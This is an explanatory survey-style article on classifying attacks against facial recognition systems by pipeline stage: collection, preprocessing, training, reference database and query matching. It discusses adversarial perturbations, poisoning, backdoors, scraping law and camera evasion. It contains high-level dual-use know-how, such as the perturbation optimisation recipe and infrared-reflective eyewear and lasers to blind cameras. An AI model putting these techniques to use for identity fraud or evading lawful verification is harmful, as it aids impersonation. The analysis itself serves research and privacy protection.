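# Classifying attacks on facial recognition systems by pipeline stage

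## How a facial recognition system works and what counts as an attack

A facial recognition system identifies a person, or checks that they are who they claim to be, by comparing an image of their face with stored data about known faces. Police forces use these systems to identify suspects, border agencies to check travellers, shops and offices for security, and phone makers to let owners unlock their phones. Research began in the 1960s, when Woody Bledsoe, Helen Chan Wolf and Charles Bisson had a person mark facial features on each photograph so that a computer could compare the distances between them. Modern systems rely on deep neural networks, which learn from very large sets of labelled photos how to tell one face from another.

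People also try to make these systems fail. Some alter the photos they post online, some hold another person's picture up to a camera, and some tamper with the images an operator uses to build the system. These techniques have little in common, but each acts on a particular step of the same process. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools for avoiding recognition, proposes sorting them by that step.

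### One photo, from camera to answer

Suppose a camera in a shop doorway photographs person P walking past two other customers. This is the collection step. Operators also collect images from the web. The American company Clearview AI, for example, had scraped more than three billion by 2020.

Next, a face detector, a model that draws a rectangle around each face it finds, should find three faces in this picture. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, name the neural networks MTCNN and RetinaFace among the leading detectors. Both also locate landmarks on the face, usually five points: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth. The software rotates, scales and shifts the image until P's five points lie as close as possible to five fixed positions, then cuts out a small square around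 them. This alignment makes a tilted head and an upright one look much alike. Kilany and Mahfouz cite FaceNet, an influential model from 2015, whose accuracy on a standard test rose from 98.87% to 99.63% with alignment, which cut its errors by about two thirds.

The square then goes into the feature extractor, a neural network that turns it into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (commonly several hundred) that represents the face. The individual numbers don't have to measure anything recognizable, such as the width of the nose, but the lists must be more similar for photos of the same person than for photos of different people.

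Finally, the system compares P's embedding with those in its reference database, each labeled with a name. If the closest one is similar enough, the system returns its name. Otherwise, it returns no match.

A compact notation, adapted from Wenger and colleagues, covers all of this:

- $x$ is the query image, the picture of the face to identify.
- $G$ is preprocessing: detection, landmarks, alignment and cropping.
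- $f$ is the feature extractor, so $f(G(x))$ is the embedding.
- $D$ is the reference database.
- $C$ is the classifier, the rule that searches $D$ and decides.

The system's answer is then $C(f(G(x)), D)$. The functions are applied from the inside out, so a failure at one stage can affect the later ones. For example, if $G$ finds no face in the picture, $f$ has nothing to work on.

### Building the system and running it

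The operator must first build the system and enrol people in it, which takes two sets of images. Training images, often millions of them, teach $f$ to tell faces apart in general. Reference images show the particular people the operator wants to recognise, and the operator passes these images through $G$ and $f$ to fill $D$. The system can therefore recognise P even if its extractor never saw P in training; one labelled photo in $D$ may be enough. Wenger and colleagues report that large companies and government agencies often buy or license a finished extractor instead of training their own. A flaw in one extractor may therefore affect many systems.

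Run-time recognition applies the same $G$ and $f$ to a new photo and then searches $D$. The two phases can overlap because operators sometimes add query images to the database, where they can determine the results of later queries. Wenger and colleagues give the example of the US border agency, which adds pictures of foreign travellers taken at entry points to a larger government database as references.

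Systems also differ in their task. Identification, or one-to-many recognition, compares a face with everyone in the database to find out who it is. Verification, or one-to-one recognition, compares a face with a single claimed identity, as when a phone checks whether a face is its owner's. Wenger and colleagues treat verification as the special case in which $D$ holds one person, and leave it out of their survey, mainly because people usually consent to it. A general account of attacks has to include it, since a fraudster trying to open somebody else's phone or bank account is attacking verification.

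Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, distinguishes two forms of identification in *Face Recognition*. In "lights out" use, the system's answer is accepted without human review. In an investigation, the system returns a fixed number of top candidates, however weak the matches, and a person reviews them.

### Similarity, thresholds and the two kinds of error

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings $u$ and $v$ are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

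$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Some systems measure straight-line distance instead. For embeddings scaled to length 1, this gives the same ranking because the squared distance equals $2-2\cos(u,v)$. The match threshold is the lowest similarity at which the system counts two embeddings as the same person.

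A toy version with only two numbers per embedding makes this easy to picture. Each face is then an arrow on a flat page, and only its direction matters. P's clean photos point near 0 degrees and person Q's near 90 degrees. The database holds one reference for each, at exactly those angles, and the threshold is a cosine of 0.5, which corresponds to 60 degrees. Four query photos then fare as follows:

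| Angle of the query | Similarity to P | Similarity to Q | Answer in identification | Verification against P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.17 | P | accepted |
| 50° | 0.64 | 0.77 | Q | accepted |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.98 | Q | rejected |
| −65° | 0.42 | −0.91 | no match | rejected |

The photo at 50 degrees passes the threshold for both people, so identification returns the closer match, Q. Verification against P still accepts it, and an investigator reading a list of candidates would find P in second place. If P had produced this photo to hide, it would have worked against a system that returns only the closest match, but not against verification or a candidate list.

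In several hundred dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to perpendicular. Most ways of leaving P's neighbourhood therefore lead to nobody in particular, whereas on the flat page an arrow leaving P in the wrong direction soon runs into Q. This should make escaping a match easier than matching a chosen stranger, and Kilany and Mahfouz likewise describe attacks aimed at a specific wrong answer as more complicated.

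Facial recognition systems can produce false matches and false non-matches without an attack. A false match occurs when the embeddings of two different people score at or above the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two embeddings of the same person score below it. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that produce a false match, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that produce a false non-match. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so no setting is neutral and the operator picks one to suit a policy.

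A score has meaning only within the system that produced it. Grother compares two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An Idemia algorithm gives them a score of 6803.72 and a Paravision algorithm gives 0.4118, both strong matches. A 2014 NEC algorithm gives 0.562, which is a failed match.

Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. If every comparison with a stranger carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search through 12 million references would return about twelve wrong people. To limit false matches to one search in a thousand, the chance per comparison would have to be about one in 12 billion. This calculation is simplified, since real databases contain twins, siblings and people enrolled twice under different names.

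A single threshold also produces different false match rates for different groups of people. Grother gives an example for men aged 20 to 35, using one algorithm at a fixed threshold. The rate at which two different men born in the same region falsely matched ranged from about 1 in 24,000 comparisons to 1 in 1,550, depending on the region. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that such gaps had not closed by September 2026.

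### How accurate recognition is now

The main public measure of accuracy comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests developers' algorithms on photographs that it withholds from them. In one round of the one-to-one test, an algorithm from the company Iris ID failed to match 1.08% of the pairs of border photos that showed the same person, at a threshold that accepted one in a million pairs showing different people. That error rate ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

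One-to-many search is harder, but the best systems are still very good at it. In 2018 NIST found that the most accurate algorithm could search 12 million people with an error rate below 0.2%, given good portraits. By July 2024 an NEC algorithm missed 0.15% of the people it should have found while raising a false alarm in one search per thousand, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The two figures come from different tests, so comparing them reveals little about the pace of progress. In August 2026 developers were competing on profile views and scale as the gaps in accuracy narrowed, according to *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026). In the September round a little-known American newcomer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose up the one-to-many rankings, according to *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate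 facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026).

Difficult photos show the change better than averages do. Grother put a personal portrait from 2004 into a gallery with 12 million other people, then had ten algorithms search for it using snapshots from other years. In the 2026 version, a full-profile snapshot was among those that returned the portrait in first place with a high score. For one of the few snapshots that still failed, the portrait was not among the first 50 candidates. Photos taken in childhood are a weak point. A 2024 Clearview AI algorithm failed to find 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men ten years after they were photographed in their early teens.

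According to Grother, face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, the image is reasonably good, and nobody has manipulated the image. Because of that last condition, none of these accuracy figures measures how well the system will hold up against manipulated images.

### What counts as an attack, and who attacks

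An attack is a deliberate act meant to make the system give a wrong answer, or no answer. For a person P who does not want to be recognised, Wenger and colleagues write success as $C(f(G(x_P)), D)\neq P$, where $x_P$ is a photo of P. Intention separates an attack from a fault. Police in Michigan arrested Robert Williams, and police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks, after facial recognition searches misidentified them, though nobody had attacked the systems. The definition is broad enough to include a person who only stops an operator from collecting usable photos. It excludes lawsuits and campaigns for regulation, which may well do more to limit facial recognition but act on the operator rather than the system.

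"Attacker" here describes a role and implies no blame. Many attackers are private people avoiding surveillance. Wenger and colleagues assume that such a person has no access to the system and controls only their own pictures, which should still look right to friends and website visitors. They also assume that the operator is scanning everyone rather than targeting this person. They expect existing tools to fail against an operator who hires a private investigator.

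Fraudsters usually want to pass as someone else. Grother describes an accomplice applying for a passport with a photo blended from two faces, so that a second person can travel on the document. Suspects and people already in an immigration database want a search to miss them, which is technically the same goal as the private citizen's. Researchers and operators attack systems to find weak points, and Kilany and Mahfouz describe how developers then harden models by training them on the attack images. Because one method can serve all of these people, it makes sense to classify it by what it does to the system and judge the motive separately.

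### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Evasion changes the input to the finished system. In the toy example, P alters a query photo so that its arrow moves from 5 degrees to −70 degrees, and the system finds no match. Poisoning changes the training or reference images the operator uses to build the system, so that it makes errors later. For example, if an altered photo has put P's reference at 80 degrees, an unaltered query photo of P at 0 degrees scores only 0.17 against it, and the system fails to recognise P.

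A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model and activated by a chosen trigger. An extractor with a backdoor might map any photo of someone wearing a particular pair of glasses to 90 degrees, so that the system identifies them as Q, while handling every other photo normally. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor unless someone in the test photos wore those glasses. Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning the training images, but an attacker who can edit the model directly doesn't need to.

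These words describe how an attack works. Two others describe its result: dodging means not being matched to oneself, and impersonation means being matched to a particular other person. The literature uses all these terms inconsistently. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation", while Grother calls it "evasion" and calls impersonation "spoofing". In machine learning, an evasion attack can aim at either result, so a reader of a biometrics paper should check which sense of "evasion" it uses.

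### Adversarial perturbations

Many attacks on facial recognition, at several different steps, use the same tool. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen by optimisation to alter a model's output. For dodging, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the photo $x$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(G(x+\delta)),\,v_P\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

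where $v_P$ is P's reference embedding and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change, for instance the most that any pixel may move. For impersonation the attacker maximises the similarity to $v_Q$ instead. A neural network is differentiable, so anyone who has a copy can compute, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would push the similarity the right way. The attacker nudges all the pixels accordingly, trims the result back to the limit and repeats.

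Changes too faint to notice can make the system mistake one person for another. A common explanation is that an image has so many pixels. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 numbers. If the output were simply a weighted sum of them with weights $w_i$, moving each number by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the output would raise it by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. That total grows with the number of pixels, while each single change stays tiny. Real extractors are not weighted sums, but for small changes to the input they seem to behave enough like them for the argument to apply. Random noise of the same size changes the output far less because its effects mostly cancel out.

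How well an attacker can do this depends on what they know. In a white-box attack, they have access to the model and its parameters, so they can compute exactly which direction to change each pixel. In a black-box attack, they lack this access and may compute the perturbation on a different model, hoping that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Kilany and Mahfouz add an intermediate case, in which the attacker needs full access to the model only once, to train a generator of adversarial images. They doubt that white-box conditions are common in practice, since operators rarely publish their parameters. Success in a white-box experiment is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on a commercial system whose model no outsider has seen.

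Attacks also differ in where the change happens. A digital attack alters the image data, while a physical attack alters the scene in front of the camera with make-up, printed glasses, a mask or light. A physical attack has to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting, and after the alignment and cropping in $G$. Showing something to the operator's camera is called a presentation attack, and international standards cover this type of attack. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds false image data directly into the system.

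Many verification systems add a component for presentation attack detection, which tries to tell a live face from a photo, a screen or a mask. NIST tests recognition and image analysis in separate programmes, and Grother lists presentation attack detection under image analysis, so a high rank for recognition does not imply a good detector. A mask attack that reaches 90 degrees in the embedding space still fails if the detector rejects the mask. However, the detector only covers the operator's own cameras, so it does not check a photo that somebody perturbs before posting and the operator later scrapes from the web.

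## The five stages and how to record an attack

Wenger and colleagues, who released their survey in 2021 and published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, divide facial recognition into five stages. They file each attack under the stage that the attacker wants to disrupt:

1. Image collection
2. Preprocessing (detection, alignment and cropping)
3. Training of the feature extractor
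4. Creation of the reference database
5. Query matching

Building the system and enrolling people uses stages 1 to 4, while recognising a face in a new photo uses stages 1, 2 and 5. Attacks on collection and preprocessing (stages 1 and 2) can therefore affect either phase, depending on which photos they reach. Someone who keeps their photos off the web denies the operator a reference image, unless the operator already has one, such as a passport photo. Covering their face in a shop still works in that case, because it denies the operator a query image.

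### Why the cuts fall where they do

Wenger and colleagues divide the process at the points where the system comes into contact with people and their images, because an outsider can act there. An engineer would probably divide the software by function, into steps for detection, computing embeddings and search.

The feature extractor $f$ therefore has its own stage only while it is being trained. After training, an attack that makes $f$ produce a misleading embedding belongs to stage 4 if the operator uses the photo as a reference and to stage 5 if the operator uses it as a query, even if the network and the perturbation are identical in both cases.

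The notation from the previous section makes the difference easier to see. Let a prime mark whatever the attacker has altered. An attack on the reference database succeeds when

$$C(f(G(x_P)),\,D')\neq P,$$

so a clean query meets a corrupted database. An attack on query matching succeeds when

$$C(f(G(x'_P)),\,D)\neq P,$$

so an altered query meets a correct database. Wenger and colleagues make these conditions explicit. For stage 4 they assume that the extractor is well trained, and for stage 5 that the database holds accurate embeddings of P. An attack on stage 3 replaces $f$ itself with a worse extractor $f'$.

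They also expect the division to suit older systems, which described faces using statistical methods instead of neural networks. Those systems also had to collect, process and recognise images.

### Target, action and desired effect

For each stage, Wenger and colleagues describe what the attacker aims at, what the attacker does and what failure should follow.

| Stage | Target | Action | Desired effect |
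|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Image collection | The photos the operator wants | Block scraping, withhold photos, hide the face or disrupt the camera | The operator gets no usable photo of P |
| 2a. Preprocessing: preventing detection | The face detector in $G$ | Add a perturbation to the photo, to P's clothing or to the camera lens | $G$ returns nothing that $f$ can use |
| 2b. Preprocessing: removing identity | The identity information in the photo | Replace P's face with an artificial one | $G$ returns a usable face that is not P's |
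| 3. Training of the feature extractor | $f$, while the operator trains it | Poison the training images | $f$ becomes less accurate |
| 4. Creation of the reference database | P's entry in $D$ | Alter P's reference photos | $D$ holds a wrong embedding, so clean photos of P fail to match |
| 5. Query matching | The comparison that $C$ makes | Alter the query photo, or what the camera sees | The query fails to match P's correct reference |

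Stage 2 covers two quite different kinds of attack. In 2a, the photo still shows P, but the software can't find the face. An attack of type 2b changes the face so that it no longer belongs to P, and the software then processes it as designed. A better face detector might therefore defeat a 2a attack, but it would do nothing against 2b. Attacks of type 2a rely on adversarial perturbations, whereas 2b mostly uses generative models that rebuild the face with its identity removed.

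### What Wenger and colleagues assume

Their attacker is the private person described earlier, who has no special access and faces an operator scanning everyone. This person can alter their own photos but may not control the ones the operator uses. Wenger and colleagues rate this control as high for photos taken in a research study, medium for photos that people post on their own social media, and low for photos from friends' accounts, surveillance cameras and government databases. Many large operators take their reference photos from sources rated low. The FBI has used state driving licence photos and the US border agency uses passport photos, and a person cannot influence either by perturbing every selfie before posting it.

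Wenger and colleagues also restrict the survey to tools that alter an image only slightly, as measured by the kind of norm that limited $\delta$ in the previous section. They reason that people are more likely to use privacy tools that require little effort, and they acknowledge the restriction as a limitation. They don't apply it strictly, since their list includes tools that visibly replace the face, as well as CV Dazzle, a 2010 project that used conspicuous make-up to defeat face detectors.

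Wenger and colleagues exclude verification systems. They therefore leave out the tool FishyFace, which poisons the data used to train a one-person verification model, but they include Fawkes, which poisons reference photos to counter large-scale identification.

The stages would easily carry over to verification, but the assumptions would not. A fraudster at a bank's login screen has to pass as a particular person rather than evade an operator who is scanning everyone. An employee who edits the reference database directly is clearly attacking stage 4, but also breaks the assumption about access. It is safer to classify such attacks by stage and note separately which assumptions they break.

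### An older scheme for computer incidents

Describing an attack by its target, action and result is an old idea in computer security. Organisations kept records of security incidents but used different terms, so nobody could combine or compare the records. Howard and Longstaff (1998) wrote *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* to solve this problem. In *Security Incidents on the Internet*, Howard (1998) had already classified 4,299 incidents reported between 1989 and 1995 to Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center, which responds to Internet security incidents.

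The smallest unit in Howard and Longstaff's scheme is an event, an action directed at a target and intended to change its state. They list eleven actions, such as probe, copy and modify, and seven targets, ranging from a user's account to a network of networks. Many events are harmless, such as logging in to one's own account.

An event becomes part of an attack when somebody seeks a result that the system's owner has not authorised. An attack has five parts: a tool, the vulnerability it exploits, an action, the target of that action and the unauthorised result. An incident is a group of attacks linked by who carried them out, what the attackers wanted, or where and when they acted.

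The event and its result closely match Wenger and colleagues' target, action and desired effect. Their scheme has no counterpart to the vulnerability, perhaps because so many of the attacks they cover exploit the same vulnerability. Howard and Longstaff call a weakness a design vulnerability if even a perfect implementation would have it, and a neural network's sensitivity to perturbations seems to qualify.

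Howard and Longstaff's scheme also counts actions that fail to change the target. This settles whether to include failed attacks, a question that comes up often in research on facial recognition. Applying the scheme here means recording the effect the attacker wanted separately from any evidence that the effect occurred.

Howard and Longstaff's distinction between attacks and incidents is just as useful. Real intruders use several methods, so a single label for the whole intrusion would have to cover several categories. Howard and Longstaff instead classify each attack separately and then group the attacks into an incident. A research paper that tests several attacks needs the same treatment.

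### How to record an attack

Wenger and colleagues' categories can be turned into a short procedure, with one field added for the point of entry, which their table lacks.

1. Name the point of entry, where the attacker's change first reaches the system. Note how it arrives: through a camera, in an edited file or by direct access to stored data.
2. Find the target, the component that the attacker wants to fail. This determines the stage. For a perturbation, the quantity being optimised usually settles the matter. If the attacker lowers a face detector's confidence, the target is preprocessing. If the attacker lowers the similarity between a query and a correct reference, it is query matching.
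3. State the action and the desired effect, in terms of what the attacker does and what should go wrong.
4. Record the attacker's knowledge: white-box, black-box or both.
5. Record the setting, physical or digital.
6. Record the targeting: "targeted" for impersonation, "untargeted" if any failure to identify P will do.
7. Name any real system on which researchers tested the attack, and check that they tested it in the setting recorded at step 5.

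The point of entry is worth recording because it affects how hard the attack is. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of 112 methods for hiding identity, sorts methods by whether the change happens before, during or after image capture. A pattern worn on the face has to survive the lens, sensor noise, the camera's own processing and image compression before it reaches the recognition software. Someone who edits the finished file avoids the lens and the sensor, so two attacks with the same target can differ greatly in difficulty.

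It helps to check which side a paper calls the attacker before copying its terms into a record. *AuraMask* (2026), which presents a toolkit for photo filters that hinder recognition, deliberately reverses the usual roles by calling the recognition system the attacker and the person avoiding it the defender. What it calls a defence would go into the record as an attack.

### Recording the adversarial eyeglass frames

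In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues designed patterned eyeglass frames that make a recognition system misidentify the wearer. The frames enter the system at image collection, when a camera photographs the wearer, but the attack targets a later stage.

The camera works normally and produces an accurate picture of someone wearing unusual glasses. The researchers expected preprocessing to work normally too. They aligned the faces to a standard pose before passing them to the networks, and designed patterns that would tolerate small shifts in the position of the frames. They also ruled out poisoning, since their attacker acts only after the system has been trained. They optimised the probability that the trained network would assign to an identity, so the record belongs under stage 5, query matching.

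The attack stays in stage 5 even though the networks in the experiment did not search a database of embeddings. Two of them took their features from an existing face network and added a final layer that chose among 10 or 143 known people, and Wenger and colleagues allow the classifier $C$ to be a layer of this kind. "Dodging" does mean something different here, because such a network always outputs one of the known people unless the operator sets a minimum probability. Without that minimum, a successful dodge identifies the wearer as another person and never returns "no match".

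Sharif and colleagues tested more than the worn frames, and one record can't describe all of it accurately. Three of their attacks look like this:

| Field | Printed frames worn by a person | Frames added to digital photos | Changes to digital photos that hide a face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of entry | Image collection, through a camera | Image collection, in an edited file | Image collection, in an edited file |
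| Target | Query matching (5) | Query matching (5) | Face detection (2a) |
| Action | Wear a perturbation | Add a perturbation | Add a perturbation |
| Desired effect | Dodging or impersonation | Impersonation | No face detected |
| Knowledge | White-box | Black-box | White-box |
| Setting | Physical | Digital | Digital |
| Targeting | Both | Targeted | Untargeted |
| Tested on | Two networks that the researchers trained | Face++, a commercial recognition service | Viola-Jones, a widely used face detector |

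They also tried the white-box frames on digital images, which would make a fourth record.

Wenger and colleagues give all this a single row. It lists the frames under stage 5, with "both" for knowledge, setting and targeting, and names Face++ as the real system tested. Each entry is correct, but Sharif and colleagues tested Face++ only digitally, after training it to recognise just ten people. From the row alone, a reader could easily conclude that somebody had fooled Face++ by wearing printed glasses in front of a camera.

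### Recounting the table of tools

Wenger and colleagues apply the framework to a table of published tools. The fuller version of the table has 34 rows, which break down as follows:

| Stage | Tools | White-box only | Includes a physical attack | Tested on a real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Image collection | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2a. Preventing detection | 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2b. Removing identity | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
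| 3. Training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Reference database | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5. Query matching | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 34 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

The accompanying text gives different totals: 30 proposals, of which 7 assume white-box access and 12 have been tested on at least one real system. The difference seems to come from a late addition to the table. In the other version of the survey, Wenger and colleagues list 32 tools, and leaving out the two under image collection gives exactly 30, 7 and 12. The fuller table adds one white-box attack on object detectors and one method of poisoning training data, but the totals in the text stayed the same. The discrepancy is small and doesn't affect their argument, but anyone citing the figures should say whether they come from the text or the table.

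The column for real systems contains no confirmed case of a physical attack on a commercial face recognition service. Three of its 12 tests used physical attacks, but on versions of YOLO, a general object detector that does not identify faces. That leaves nine tools tested on face recognition services. Besides the three tested on YOLO, seven tools have a physical form. Of these, the eyeglass frames were tested on Face++ only as digital images, one attack using projected light has a question mark in the column, and five have no real-system test listed.

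The row counts also don't show how often people use each kind of attack. Wenger and colleagues attribute the concentration in stages 2 and 5 to the popularity of research on adversarial perturbations. Masks and hats, probably the most common ways of avoiding recognition, have no row under image collection, although the survey discusses them there. Impersonation is also scarce, as one might expect from a survey about people who want to avoid being recognised. Only eight tools, all in stage 5, can aim for a chosen identity.

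### How good a classification is it?

Howard and Longstaff give six tests for a satisfactory classification. Its categories should be mutually exclusive, so that an attack fits only one, and exhaustive, so that every attack fits somewhere. They should be unambiguous, and repeated use should give the same result whoever does the classifying. People in the field should find them logical enough to accept. The categories should also be useful for understanding the subject. Howard and Longstaff expect any real scheme to fall short on some of these tests.

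The stages are not mutually exclusive. Wenger and colleagues note that a mask can count as avoiding image capture or as removing identity. Howard and Longstaff's categories of tools also overlapped, since a toolkit can contain scripts and a script consists of commands, so they classified each attack by the most sophisticated tool used. For facial recognition, classifying an attack by its target, not its point of entry, usually resolves the overlap. This rule fails when an attack has several targets. *Ghost Attack* (2026), for example, uses a reflected image to defeat face recognition and two fraud detectors at once.

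The framework is not exhaustive, because many verification systems check whether a face is live and none of the five stages includes this check. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes two ways to add it. The system can discard suspected fakes before matching, or do both and combine the results. The gap makes sense in a survey that leaves out verification, but it matters for anyone classifying fraud, who can record the liveness check as the target but has no stage number to give it.

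Repeatability is harder to judge. Russell (2002), in *Re: Taxonomies*, a message to the Bugtraq security mailing list, dismissed Howard's scheme as a way of accumulating attributes, with no decision tree or repeatable method. A similar complaint could apply to Wenger and colleagues, who explain what attacks on each stage do but give no step-by-step rule for borderline cases. For example, one tool in their table distorts facial landmarks. They assign it to stage 5, but a reader with only that description might choose stage 2, because software locates landmarks during preprocessing. Asking which component the attacker wants to fail should reduce such disagreements, though it requires reading how the attack works and not just its summary.

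Usefulness is the framework's main strength, because the stage of an attack indicates what could undo it. Poisoned training images lose their effect if the operator licenses a different extractor. A corrupted reference becomes much less effective once the operator obtains a clean photo of the same person. Altering a query image protects the person only in that query, so they have to repeat the attack whenever a camera might capture them. Wenger and colleagues use such differences to compare the stages by how long protection lasts, whom it covers and what burden it imposes.

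## Attacks on image collection

An attack on image collection keeps the operator from getting a usable photo of person P. Operators either scrape pictures that people have posted online or take pictures with their own cameras. Scraped photos often come with a name or a link to a profile, so the operator can use them as references. The operator usually doesn't know who the people in a street camera's images are, so those images serve as queries. Some camera images can also be references, such as those from a border desk, where people have just shown a passport and the operator knows their names.

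### How much operators have already scraped

Clearview AI, which sells face search to police and government agencies, had just over three billion images in 2020. It had 40 billion by November 2023 and 50 billion by June 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. A February 2026 contract gave the US border agency access to more than 60 billion, according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026). Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, now lists more than 70 billion.

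PimEyes, a face search engine open to anyone, is smaller. It held about 900 million faces around 2021, according to *Face Recognition for the Masses*. On its home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, the company now advertises more than 10 billion images and over 50 million index updates a day. Both companies' recent figures are self-reported, and one person can account for many images.

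### Blocking scrapers and withholding photos

Websites can limit how many pages a visitor loads in a given time, cap how much data a visitor downloads, and use machine learning to detect automated visits. Wenger and colleagues report that platforms already do all of this, but that a large share of scraping still escapes detection because scrapers adapt. The defences also block some genuine visitors and are expensive to run, so platforms have reasons not to make them too strict. The platform is the attacker in these cases, because P can't set a rate limit on somebody else's website.

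Blocking most scraping may still leave P exposed, since one labelled photo can be enough for a reference. Suppose P appears in 20 labelled photos online and the platforms' defences have a 90% chance of protecting each one. If the outcomes are independent, the operator gets at least one photo with probability $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. In practice the outcomes are correlated, because a scraper that reaches one profile probably takes everything in it. Correlation lowers the figure, but repeated scraping raises it again.

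P can also withhold photos, but P's friends post photos of P too, and P can't solve that problem alone. Wenger and colleagues discuss proposals for "data leverage", in which users of a platform withhold data together to gain some control over what technology companies do with it. These proposals aren't specific to facial recognition, but acting together could help with the photos that friends post.

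Removing photos later is harder. PimEyes helps people ask websites to take pictures down. By July 2025, it had handled nearly 582,000 requests that year, and 58% had succeeded, according to Biometric Update's *Pimeyes’ new tool will be able to search billions of faces* (2025). Even a successful request does not delete copies that another operator has already scraped.

Operators can also buy images, which defences against scraping do not prevent. Clearview tried to buy mugshots and Social Security numbers for its database, but the deal later fell apart, according to 404 Media's *Facial Recognition Company Clearview Attempted to Buy Social Security Numbers and Mugshots*.

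### Legal bans on scraping

Legal bans don't count as attacks, but they aim to close the same source. The EU's AI Act has banned untargeted scraping for face databases since 2 February 2025. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, lists four conditions that must all hold:

- Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The purpose is to create or expand a facial recognition database.
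- The system fills the database by untargeted scraping, meaning that it gathers faces indiscriminately.
- The images come from the internet or from CCTV footage.

The ban applies even to scrapers that obey robots.txt, the file in which a website lists pages that crawlers should not visit. Posting a photo of oneself does not count as consent to its use in a facial recognition database.

However, the ban does not cover scraping without AI or targeted searches for particular people, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The ban also does not seem to stop police from using databases built by scraping before it took effect. An operator that already holds billions of faces could therefore lose the right to add more but still search the ones it has.

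Enforcement has also been slow. Köver (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces"), found that PimEyes was still selling subscriptions in Germany in October 2026. The German government had named the Bundesnetzagentur the responsible authority only that summer. The agency had received one complaint about PimEyes and would not comment on any proceedings.

PimEyes may also dispute that the ban applies. Its director, Giorgi Gobronidze, told Biometric Update that the search engine compares general visual features of photographs and extracts no biometric data. This is hard to reconcile with the company's home page, which advertises "advanced face recognition technology". His claim may also make no legal difference, because the Bundesnetzagentur describes a facial recognition database by its function of comparing a face with stored faces to find likely matches.

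Under older data protection law, Italy and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30 million in 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The database kept growing throughout. In Britain, the Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026 on a £7.5 million fine and on how far UK law reaches foreign companies, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). Such an order would remove images the operator already has, which blocking scrapers can't do.

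### Hiding from cameras

The simplest way to prevent a camera from capturing a usable image is to cover the face with a mask, hat or scarf, or to turn away. During the June 2020 protests in the United States, nonprofit organisations compiled advice for protesters on obscuring their faces. Later that year, an artist in China used a map of street cameras to guide people past them, telling them how to position their heads and bodies. Wenger and colleagues cite both cases and take the second as evidence that careful people can avoid capture even under heavy surveillance. However, this requires knowing where every camera is, which is unrealistic when any passer-by may have a phone.

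Partial hiding is much less reliable. IAPP's *Paid face search engine finds photos from across the internet* reports that when the New York Times tested PimEyes, it mostly identified photos of journalists correctly, even when they wore sunglasses or a mask or had turned away. Grother's successful search with a full-profile snapshot is further evidence. Covering part of the face counts as an attack on collection, but it succeeds only if too little of the face remains visible for the matcher to work.

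People can also disrupt the camera itself. A bright laser pointed at the lens saturates the sensor, driving its pixels to their maximum value so that they record no detail. Fabric or an opaque sticker over the lens blocks the view. Both methods are conspicuous because the operator can see the picture go white or dark and send somebody to look. Patterned clothing, make-up and translucent lens stickers can stop software from finding a face, but these are attacks on preprocessing because the camera still takes a good picture.

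Many security cameras light the scene at night with infrared lamps, whose light is invisible to people but detected by the sensor. Eyewear with infrared-reflective frames or lenses sends much of this light back towards the camera, and the glare hides the area around the eyes. Other lenses absorb infrared, so the eyes appear dark in the image. In daylight, most colour cameras filter out infrared, so the eyewear hides little more than ordinary glasses would.

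A test of such eyewear therefore needs to specify the camera and lighting, and to check whether a current matcher can still identify the wearer from the rest of the face. A photo that looks spoiled is not enough to show that the attack worked. Wenger and colleagues also list a different kind of infrared attack, which projects computed patterns onto the face to change its embedding, and they classify it under query matching.

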